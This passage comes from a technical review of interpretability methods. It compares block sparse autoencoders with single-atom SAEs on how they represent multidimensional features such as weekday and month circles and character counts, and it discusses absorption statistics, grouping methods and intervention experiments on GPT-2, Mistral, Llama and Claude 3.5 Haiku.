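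This example is close to the actual network, because each neuron is one coordinate of the activation, so the neurons' directions are perpendicular. Fel and colleagues regard the many SAE atoms as an artifact of the method. They may be right about the particular atoms an SAE learns, but the method can't explain why the network's own neurons also divide up the orientations. A single block can contain the whole family of curves, and it makes the relation between the orientations easier to see, but the spectrum alone doesn't show that the network treats the family as one unit.

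### Block SAEs on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Dalili and Mahdavi compared blocks and atoms more broadly on layer 7 of GPT-2. Their block SAE and three single-atom SAEs each had 24,576 directions and 120 active coefficients, and were each trained on 300 million tokens. One of their main measures was absorption, a term from *A is for Absorption*. Absorption occurs when a feature that seems to have a clear meaning fails to activate on some inputs where it should, because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, an atom for words beginning with S might be inactive on "snake" if the atom for "snake" already includes the direction for the initial letter.

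They measured absorption for first letters and for ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, colours and countries. They also tested whether units that detect a family can identify its members, for example which weekday a text mentions. They allowed each family at most six directions, which could form one block or up to six atoms. For the interpretation score, a language model described a unit from examples and then predicted which new texts would activate it.

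| Measure | Three single-atom SAEs | Block SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction score | 99.6% to 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Mean first-letter absorption | 21.7% to 37.5% | 11.3% |
| Mean family absorption | 46.4% to 55.2% | 23.9% |
| Member prediction | 68.9% at best | 86.2% |
| Interpretation score | 86.3% to 88.4% | 83.2% |

The reconstruction score measures how well GPT-2 predicts the next token when the SAE's output replaces the activation. It is 100% with the original activation and 0% with zeros. The block SAE therefore degrades GPT-2's predictions three to four times as much as the others do. Its interpretation score may be lower because several related values are hard to describe in one phrase.

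The rules of the member-prediction test account for some of the gap between 86.2% and 68.9%. A unit qualified only if it was active on at least half of the family's examples. An atom that is active only on "Tuesday" would normally fail, although six such atoms would identify all seven days. In narrower SAEs with an L0 of 30, raising the budget from 6 to 24 directions did not change the accuracy of any single-atom SAE, which suggests that they had run out of qualifying atoms. The test shows that a family-wide block carries more information about the member than family-wide atoms do, but it doesn't measure how much information the atoms it excluded carry.

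The advantage of blocks also depends on what the comparison holds fixed. Dalili and Mahdavi trained SAEs with 12,288 directions at several levels of sparsity, which makes it possible to compare SAEs with similar reconstruction scores:

| SAE | L0 | Reconstruction score | Mean family absorption | Member prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 60 | 99.2% | 43.4% | 66.1% |
| BatchTopK | 60 | 99.3% | 48.1% | 56.0% |
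| Matryoshka | 60 | 99.2% | 45.9% | 59.9% |
| Blocks of six | 60 | 97.3% | 5.5% | 77.7% |
| Blocks of six | 240 | 99.3% | 36.6% | 68.0% |

At an equal L0 of 60 active coefficients, the block SAE has much lower absorption than the other SAEs but reconstructs worse. With 240 active coefficients it matches their reconstruction, but its lead over TopK shrinks to 2 points in member prediction and about 7 points in absorption, which is less than the standard deviation between training runs. Counting active units instead of coefficients favors the block SAE, because its 240 coefficients form only 40 blocks, while the other SAEs use 60 atoms.

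The first-letter results are less consistent. In the SAEs with 24,576 directions and an L0 of 60, BatchTopK had lower mean absorption than the blocks, at 9.1% against 10.7%. With 49,152 directions and an L0 of 120, TopK had lower mean absorption than the blocks, at 13.2% against 16.6%. The block SAE was also trained with normalized inputs and learning-rate warmup, while the single-atom SAEs had neither, so the block structure was not the only difference between them.

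Dalili and Mahdavi found lower family absorption for blocks at every sparsity they tested, but their test compares a whole block with a single atom. When they reduced the blocks in the main comparison from six directions to two, mean family absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the Matryoshka SAE's 46.4%. If the advantage came mainly from two-dimensional circles of weekdays and months, blocks of two should have kept much of it. Either these families fill more than two dimensions, or larger blocks do better because they can gather several concepts. One GPT-2 block holds sports, championships and awards in three separate clusters, which looks more like a collection of categories than a continuous feature.

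On Mistral 7B, mean first-letter absorption was 25.9% for the block SAE and 66.1% for a published single-atom SAE. The published SAE had twice as many directions and an L0 of 285, compared with 80 for the block SAE. The higher L0 may explain part of the gap, because absorption often rose with L0 on GPT-2. For BatchTopK, it rose from 9.1% at an L0 of 60 to 32.4% at 240.

The same two Mistral SAEs also differ in how they represent months. Around the ring of months, the largest contributions come from twelve atoms in the single-atom SAE but only two blocks in the block SAE. Inside one of those blocks, the average activations for the months form a complete ring in calendar order, a relation that no single atom can show. But since there are twelve months, the twelve atoms may list separate values rather than tile a continuous circle.

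Blocks don't stop splitting in real networks either. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained SAEs with three-dimensional blocks on DINOv3 and CLIP, a model that links images and text, and found that most of the features they examined were split among several blocks. A flat circle would have fitted into one block. So a feature can still be split when a single block has enough dimensions for its subspace, as also happened in Jerpelea and Ananthram's synthetic data.

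### Grouping atoms by their directions

Researchers can look for subspaces in an existing single-atom SAE without training a new one. Engels and colleagues linked every pair of atoms whose cosine exceeded a threshold and treated each connected set as a cluster. The method depends on the SAE tiling a subspace finely with atoms that point in similar directions.

If n atoms lie evenly around a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of cos(360°/n). With a threshold of 0.5, they link only if there are at least six atoms. A signed basis has cosines of 0 and −1, so the method would put its four atoms in four different clusters. The method is therefore more likely to miss a feature when an SAE captures it well with few atoms.

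Atoms can also point in similar directions because their features share a broader category. Suppose the atom for each of two dog breeds is the sum of a shared "dog" direction and a breed-specific direction of equal length, and all three directions are perpendicular. The two atoms then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, even though nothing varies continuously between the breeds.

### Grouping atoms by their activity

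Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine atoms, three each for colours, days and temperatures. The clearest groups came from Ising couplings and from the probability that one atom is active when another is. Cosines between decoder directions and correlations between coefficients did not recover the groups. The test is small, with 9 pairs of atoms inside the groups and 27 between them, but the result is consistent with the geometric argument that atoms for one subspace do not have to point in similar directions.

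The Ising model assigns a probability to every pattern of active and inactive atoms. If sᵢ is 1 when atom i is active and −1 when it isn't, then

p(s) ∝ exp(sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs + sum of hᵢsᵢ over all atoms).

The number hᵢ accounts for how often atom i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes the direct link between atoms i and j after accounting for all the others. If atom A often accompanies B, and B often accompanies C, then A and C will be correlated even if they have no direct link. The model can explain this correlation through B and leave the coupling between A and C near zero.

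Positive couplings are the expected sign of capture and negative ones of shattering, and Bhalla and colleagues expect a mixture in dilution.

For a circle around the origin, however, even a compact set of atoms produces a mixture of positive and negative couplings, so such a mixture is not specific to dilution. In the signed basis {u, −u, v, −v}, u is often active with v or −v but never with −u. Four of the six pairs (67%) therefore have positive couplings, and the other two have negative ones. The positive share falls as the tiling becomes finer. With 24 evenly spaced atoms and exact codes that use the two nearest, only the 24 pairs of neighbours out of 276 (9%) have positive couplings.

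Which couplings are positive is more informative than what fraction are. In both examples, the positive couplings link the atoms into a ring, in the same order as the atoms' directions around the circle. Seven unordered, mutually exclusive categories would not produce this ring. The ring also disappears if only one atom is active at a time, because every coupling is then negative.

Bhalla and colleagues applied the method without labels to a BatchTopK SAE trained on Llama. It recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new group for uncertainty and measurement error in scientific texts. They still describe it as a workaround, because atoms that respond to several concepts blur the couplings. Jerpelea and Ananthram report that they tried correlations and Ising-style couplings on SAEs of vision models without much success.

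Features that tend to occur together are particularly difficult for grouping methods. In Jerpelea and Ananthram's synthetic experiment, correlated features lowered the variance recovered by one such method, ValuePCA, from 60% to 41%, which removed most of its advantage over raw atoms. Partial correlations, like the Ising model, account for the other atoms, and the variance recovered by a method based on them fell only from 65% to 59%. Accounting for indirect links therefore helps, but it can't remove a direct association between two separate features.

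### Hierarchies, combinations and lists

*A is for Absorption* traces much splitting to hierarchies. As an SAE becomes wider, a feature for mathematics may split into features for algebra and geometry. The paper attributes absorption to the pressure for sparsity whenever features form a hierarchy, and confirms it on hundreds of SAEs. It also suggests that changing an SAE's size or sparsity won't be enough to prevent absorption.

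Absorption can closely resemble tiling. Suppose mathematics has the direction p, and algebra adds a perpendicular direction q of the same strength. One atom along p + q reconstructs a text about algebra with a lower L0 and L1 than separate atoms for p and q, so an SAE can gain by switching off the mathematics atom on algebra texts. This leaves one atom along p and another along p + q, which are 45 degrees apart and never active together. Two neighbouring atoms in an eight-atom tiling of a circle, with one active at a time, would look the same.

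A hierarchy of features is easier to distinguish from a tiled subspace when there are more atoms. Twelve atoms that tile a circle span only two dimensions, whereas atoms for twelve branches of mathematics span twelve if each branch adds its own perpendicular direction. Researchers could train wider SAEs and check whether the new atoms fall inside the span of the old ones or add directions to it. If the span kept growing, that would count against one small subspace. If it stopped growing, a hierarchy would still be possible, because a network could arrange the branches in a few dimensions.

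Another sign of absorption is that a linear classifier trained on the activations can still detect mathematics in algebra texts, even though the mathematics atom is inactive there. If the days of the week lie on a circle around the origin, no direction is common to all of them, so a linear classifier should fail to detect that a weekday is present. But a network may also mark the presence of a weekday with one direction and use a circle perpendicular to it for the particular day. The classifier would then succeed, so its success does not rule out a circle.

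Two one-dimensional features that often occur together can also look like a split two-dimensional feature. If the features are perpendicular and both have strength 1, an SAE may learn an extra atom for their combination, pointing halfway between their own atoms. Three atoms tiling a quarter of a circle would point in the same directions. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by looking at the original activations after removing the contributions of other features. The combination has length 1.41, while a point halfway along the circle would have length 1. If the two strengths vary independently, the points fill a rectangle instead of following an arc.

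Splitting can also occur when a feature takes many discrete values. It should then stop once each value has its own atom, apart from duplicates, whereas on a continuous circle further atoms can still lower the L1 penalty. Inputs with intermediate meanings, such as the early and late Mondays that Engels and colleagues tried in Mistral, test more directly whether the feature is continuous.

Splitting alone isn't enough to distinguish a tiled subspace from a hierarchy or a set of separate features. The base64 example that first drew attention to splitting looks more like a hierarchy, because letters, digits and encoded text have no obvious values between them. The atoms for the last digits of years suggest separate features, while curve orientations in InceptionV1 have a natural continuous range.

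### How close neighbouring atoms are

If SAEs often tiled subspaces finely, many atoms would have a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. Michaud and colleagues looked for such neighbours in the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The cosines between atoms and their nearest neighbours were well above those between random directions, but few were extremely high.

In some of these SAEs, between 10 and 100 atoms had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. In an SAE with about 262,000 atoms, Michaud and colleagues found that every such neighbour was dead, meaning that it did not activate once across more than 250 million tokens. The pairs were therefore not dividing a feature between them. Many of the active atoms in these pairs responded to single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether training had begun to tile a subspace there and then switched off one atom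 of each pair when the two came too close.

An SAE with 7,680 atoms, trained on InceptionV1 with an L1 penalty, had many more close neighbours among its atoms. These neighbours could be a sign of tiling, but they could also be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage.

A test that requires very high cosines between atoms detects only fine tilings. If atoms lie evenly around a circle, neighbours have a cosine of 0.62 with seven atoms, 0.87 with 12 and 0.966 with 24. It takes 26 atoms to exceed 0.97. For a feature that fills eight dimensions, the area count used for covering a sphere suggests that it would take more than 100,000 evenly spread atoms for neighbours to be that close. The Gemma Scope result therefore makes very fine tilings of circles unlikely to be common, but it provides little evidence about coarse tilings or features of many dimensions, which pose the greater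 risk of crowding out rare features.

Dalili and Mahdavi looked at whole clusters of atoms instead of pairs. For each cluster of more than three atoms, they counted how many dimensions were needed to explain 80% of the variance among its decoder directions. The median number of atoms per dimension was 2.18 in a GPT-2 SAE and 1.67 in a Mistral SAE. They read this as a sign that many atoms share a low-dimensional structure.

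A ratio above 1 is not enough to show this. If a cluster's atoms are all at equal angles to one another and share no smaller subspace, the 80% rule still gives a ratio between 1.25 and 1.5. Twelve atoms around a circle would give a ratio of 6. The medians suggest that a typical cluster has some redundancy, but far less than a fine tiling of a plane would have, although a few clusters could tile a plane finely.

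Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs spend a large share of their atoms on tiling. They are also unsure what happens when a feature with few parameters spans many dimensions. Curve orientation in InceptionV1 is such a feature, with one parameter, the angle, but at least six dimensions. A signed basis for its first three modes would take twelve atoms, each active on half of all orientations. The SAE's curve atoms are each active on only a narrow wedge of orientations, so the SAE tiled this feature rather than learning a signed basis.

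## Whether networks use the subspace as one unit

An SAE can cover a subspace with many one-dimensional atoms even when the network uses that subspace as one unit, and a block can group directions that the network uses separately. Reconstruction, description length and coefficient statistics describe activations that already occur, so they can't show whether the network uses the subspace as one unit. Researchers can learn more by changing an activation partway through the computation and observing how the output changes.

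A network responds to a changed activation in the same way whether we describe the activation with a block or with atoms, so the two descriptions predict different effects only when combined with a claim about the later layers. Suppose we move an activation halfway between Monday and Tuesday on the weekday circle. If later layers respond separately to a Monday atom and a Tuesday atom, the model should behave as if the text gave weak evidence for both days. If they respond to the position on the circle, it should behave as if the time were around midnight. In both cases "Monday" and "Tuesday" should be about equally likely as the next word, so a useful test needs an output on which the two claims differ, such as how likely the model is to describe the sky as dark.

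### Swapping days and months

A circle in a network's activations doesn't guarantee that the network can calculate with it. Engels and colleagues asked language models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, about as many as by guessing, although its activations contain a circle for weekdays and another for months.

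In Mistral and Llama, they fitted a circle to the activations at the token for the starting day, using the five strongest principal components. To change Monday into Thursday, for example, they set the two circle coordinates to Thursday's position and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions. They then compared the model's scores for the original answer and the correct answer for the new day.

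In early layers, changing only the position on the circle and averaging out the rest of the activation had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the new day. Two directions at the day token are therefore nearly sufficient for this task. The circle swap also usually worked better than replacing all five principal components, but the comparison is uneven because the five-component swap left the rest of the activation unchanged, so traces of the original day could remain there.

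These swaps used only one point for each day, and seven atoms at those angles could have produced the same changes. Engels and colleagues therefore tried 2,100 combinations of angle and radius in layer 5 of Mistral, from the centre of the circle to twice its radius. They concluded from the model's preferred answers that the angle encodes the day, so neither coordinate of the plane is enough alone. But seven separate detectors, each measuring the activation along its own day's direction, would also divide the plane into seven wedges if the strongest one determined the answer, so the preferred answers don't show whether later layers use the angle as a continuous quantity.

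Another test used the plane that Engels and colleagues had found by clustering the atoms of an SAE trained on layer 8 of Mistral. At that layer, swaps in this plane put the new answer ahead of the original by an average of 2.01 logits (the model's raw scores for each word), compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the questions. When both layer-8 planes were applied at layer 6, the SAE plane still gave a lead of 2.32, but the fitted plane gave none. Clustering single atoms can therefore reveal a plane that the network uses, even if no one atom represents it.

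The swaps show that the models take the starting day or month from the circle, but not that they add by rotating around it. If they rotated, sums that go past December should be no harder than others. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B answered every month question correctly when the sum stayed within the year, but only 55% when it went past December. The paper argues that the model uses base-10 addition instead. Both findings can be true if later layers convert the position on the circle into a number before adding. The failure is not universal, since Llama 3 8B missed only one of Engels and colleagues' month questions, more than half of which go past December.

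### Moving gradually between values

Bhalla and colleagues moved activations at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B gradually from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. They used tasks that depend on the value, including naming the colour of a hex code and describing a temperature in words. They found that the output probabilities changed smoothly and predictably along the way, and concluded that the curved structure influences the model's behaviour.

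A smooth change between neighbouring values is weak evidence by itself. A network's output normally varies continuously with its activations, so the probabilities could also shift gradually between two unrelated words. A longer path is more informative. The straight line from Monday to Wednesday crosses Tuesday's direction at 62% of the circle's radius, so "Tuesday" should become the most likely answer in the middle. If each day had its own perpendicular direction, the midpoint would support Monday and Wednesday equally and add no support for Tuesday. This test can distinguish a ring from a list of categories, but it can't distinguish a block from seven atoms in the same plane, because the midpoint lies exactly along the Tuesday atom.

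Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that steering a model with one atom often works poorly because it pushes the activation off the curve. The geometry of the weekday circle supports this. Adding a full-strength Tuesday atom to a Monday activation gives a point halfway between the two days and 80% too far from the centre. But setting the Monday coefficient to zero at the same time would give exactly the Tuesday point, so researchers can avoid the problem by changing several atoms together.

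### Removing and adding a block

Dalili and Mahdavi used blocks from their Mistral 7B SAE to intervene on the model. Each block has eight directions. They chose the block that best distinguished month names from other words, and another block for weekdays. Their prompts gave a sentence and then repeated it up to the name, as in "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". At the first mention of the name, they removed the part of the layer-8 activation that lay in the block's subspace. They then measured the total probability of all month names or all weekday names as the next word.

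| What they removed | Month names | Weekday names |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| The selected block's subspace | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| The next-best block for the same concept | 85.9% | 88.1% |
| The block for the other concept | 84.7% | 88.9% |
| A random eight-dimensional subspace | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| A random vector as long as the selected component | 86.2% | 89.7% |

The random subspace is an easy control, because eight random directions out of 4,096 hold only about 0.2% of an activation's squared length on average. The random vector of equal length is a stricter control, and it also had almost no effect. The selected subspace clearly matters for these predictions. Removing it eliminated a little over half of the name's effect, measured against the 5.6% total probability that the model gives month names when an unrelated noun replaces the name. Other directions probably carry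 the rest, or earlier layers had already copied the name to later tokens.

Removing a block's directions one at a time would reveal more about whether the network uses the block as a unit than removing the whole block. Removing two unrelated features together would also affect the output, so such an effect can't show that a block is indivisible. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of irreducibility is purely statistical, but interventions could provide a similar test. If a plane holds two features that later layers use independently, there is a pair of axes along which researchers can remove one feature and leave the other's effects intact. A weekday circle has no such axes. For instance, keeping only the component along Monday's direction would turn Sunday and Tuesday into weaker versions of Monday.

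In the reverse experiment, Dalili and Mahdavi replaced the month or weekday name with an unrelated noun, such as "lamp", and added a steering vector from the selected block. The vector raised the total probability of month names from 5.6% to 34.6% at normal strength and to 78.7% at double strength. For weekdays, the probability rose from 5.0% to 52.0% and 80.1%. Vectors of the same length from other blocks or in random directions gave probabilities of at most 12%. The month vector worked even in sentences where a weekday would fit, raising the probability of month names from 0.6% to 56.8% at double strength.

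However, this experiment tested only one direction. The steering vector is the block's average contribution over all the names, and points spaced evenly around a ring average to its centre. The vector therefore mostly represents what the months have in common, and a single atom pointing the same way would have the same effect. Dalili and Mahdavi also moved activations around the rings of days and months, which changed the probabilities of the names. This tests the position on the ring, but they took the rings from the original activations, not from a block's coordinates.

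Removing one block can also make a feature look less important than it is, because other blocks may still carry the feature. Most features in DINOv3 and CLIP spread over several blocks, so Jerpelea and Ananthram had to remove quite a few at once to see an effect on a chosen set of features. They give no figures for these effects.

### How a model counts characters

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) traced how later layers act on a curve. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, places line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to count the characters since the last line break, estimate that width from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits. Its input is tokens, which don't explicitly encode their length in characters.

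A crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once, learned ten features for the character count. Each is active over its own range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and the ranges widen as the count rises. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. Two or three features are active at most points, and together the ten reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. The dictionary therefore tiles a curve that is intrinsically one-dimensional but spans about six dimensions.

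Gurnee and colleagues then set the activation's component in this subspace to zero in one early layer. The model's prediction error rose sharply only where the next token was a line break. They also replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count, and doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. They caution that removing a subspace can also damage unrelated features that lie partly in it, but they consider this less of a problem here because the count is present at nearly every token.

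The model's attention heads then compare the count with the line width. An attention head computes one vector from the current token and one from each earlier token, and draws most information from the earlier tokens whose vectors have the largest inner product with the current token's vector. Some heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, twist the curve of counts so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. Before this step, the directions for counts and line widths have a cosine of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the best-aligned pairs have a cosine close to 1, while a random head in the same layer produces almost no alignment. The inner product therefore peaks when the line is nearly full, and the same matrices work for every line width. If the counts lay along a straight line, the product of count and width would keep growing with either one and would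 not peak where they match.

The features can describe the same comparison. If the count features have coefficients cᵢ and the line-width features have coefficients eⱼ, the inner product is

the sum of cᵢ · eⱼ · mᵢⱼ over all pairs,

where mᵢⱼ is a fixed weight for each pair. With ten features on each side, there are 100 weights. If both sets lie in six-dimensional subspaces, a 6-by-6 matrix with 36 entries produces the same inner products and determines all 100 weights. The feature description is therefore accurate, but it lists as separate facts many weights that follow from one transformation. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra complexity a "complexity tax".

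The geometric description also helped Gurnee and colleagues predict parts of the mechanism. One boundary head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so it can't measure the distance to the end of the line by itself. Several heads with different offsets together produce a curve that separates these values. After finding the first head, the researchers correctly predicted that there had to be others.

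The geometry would have been hard to find without the features. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the task with probes and interventions alone and made little progress, partly because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They learned from the features that the count and the line width are separate variables, and where in the text each one appears. They relied on features alone for the steps that involve word meanings.

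This is the clearest case for treating the two descriptions as complementary. The features show which variables a prediction involves, and the curve shows how the values of one variable relate to each other and how the model compares them. But the geometric analysis required knowing the exact count at every token. For a concept such as uncertainty, which has no obvious scale, researchers may have only the features.

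The study doesn't settle the block size either. Six dimensions came from the 95% variance threshold, and the successful replacements show only that six are enough for this decision. Fewer might also work, and other tasks might use more. A single direction predicts the count well, with an R² of 0.985, although the boundary heads use the curve. The number of characters remaining covers a smaller range, and two dimensions capture 92% of its variance.

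### Comparing a block with its own atoms

None of these studies made matched changes to activations through one block and through the atoms that tile it. Researchers could do this by fitting both the block and the atoms to a few widely spaced values of a feature, such as the character count, and then using each to move the activation to held-out values. The two sets of changes would have to have the same norm, apply to the same tokens and layer, and treat the rest of the activation the same way.

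Researchers also have to decide in advance how to choose each change. If they can set the atoms' coefficients freely, they can reproduce any vector in the block, and the two interventions become identical. One fair rule would be to mix the atoms for the two nearest fitted values, weighted by their distance from the target, and to move the block's coordinates along a smooth curve through all the fitted values.

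A plain circle would be a poor choice for this test. Suppose the researchers fit six alternate months and try to reach the other six. An equal mix of neighbouring atoms gives the correct angle at 87% of the radius, while the block gives it at the full radius. If later layers depend mainly on the angle, both changes will work. The methods should differ more on a curve that bends through six dimensions, where a straight line between distant values can miss it by a wide margin.

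The score should include how often the model behaves as the new value predicts and how much its unrelated predictions change. If the block reaches the left-out values more accurately, later layers depend on a relation between values that the separate atoms don't capture. If changing one atom has an isolated effect, such as changing the last digit of a year but not the decade, that favours separate atoms. Researchers could also repeat the test with larger and smaller blocks. The best size, at least for the tasks they tested, would be the smallest one beyond which accuracy on the left-out values stops improving.
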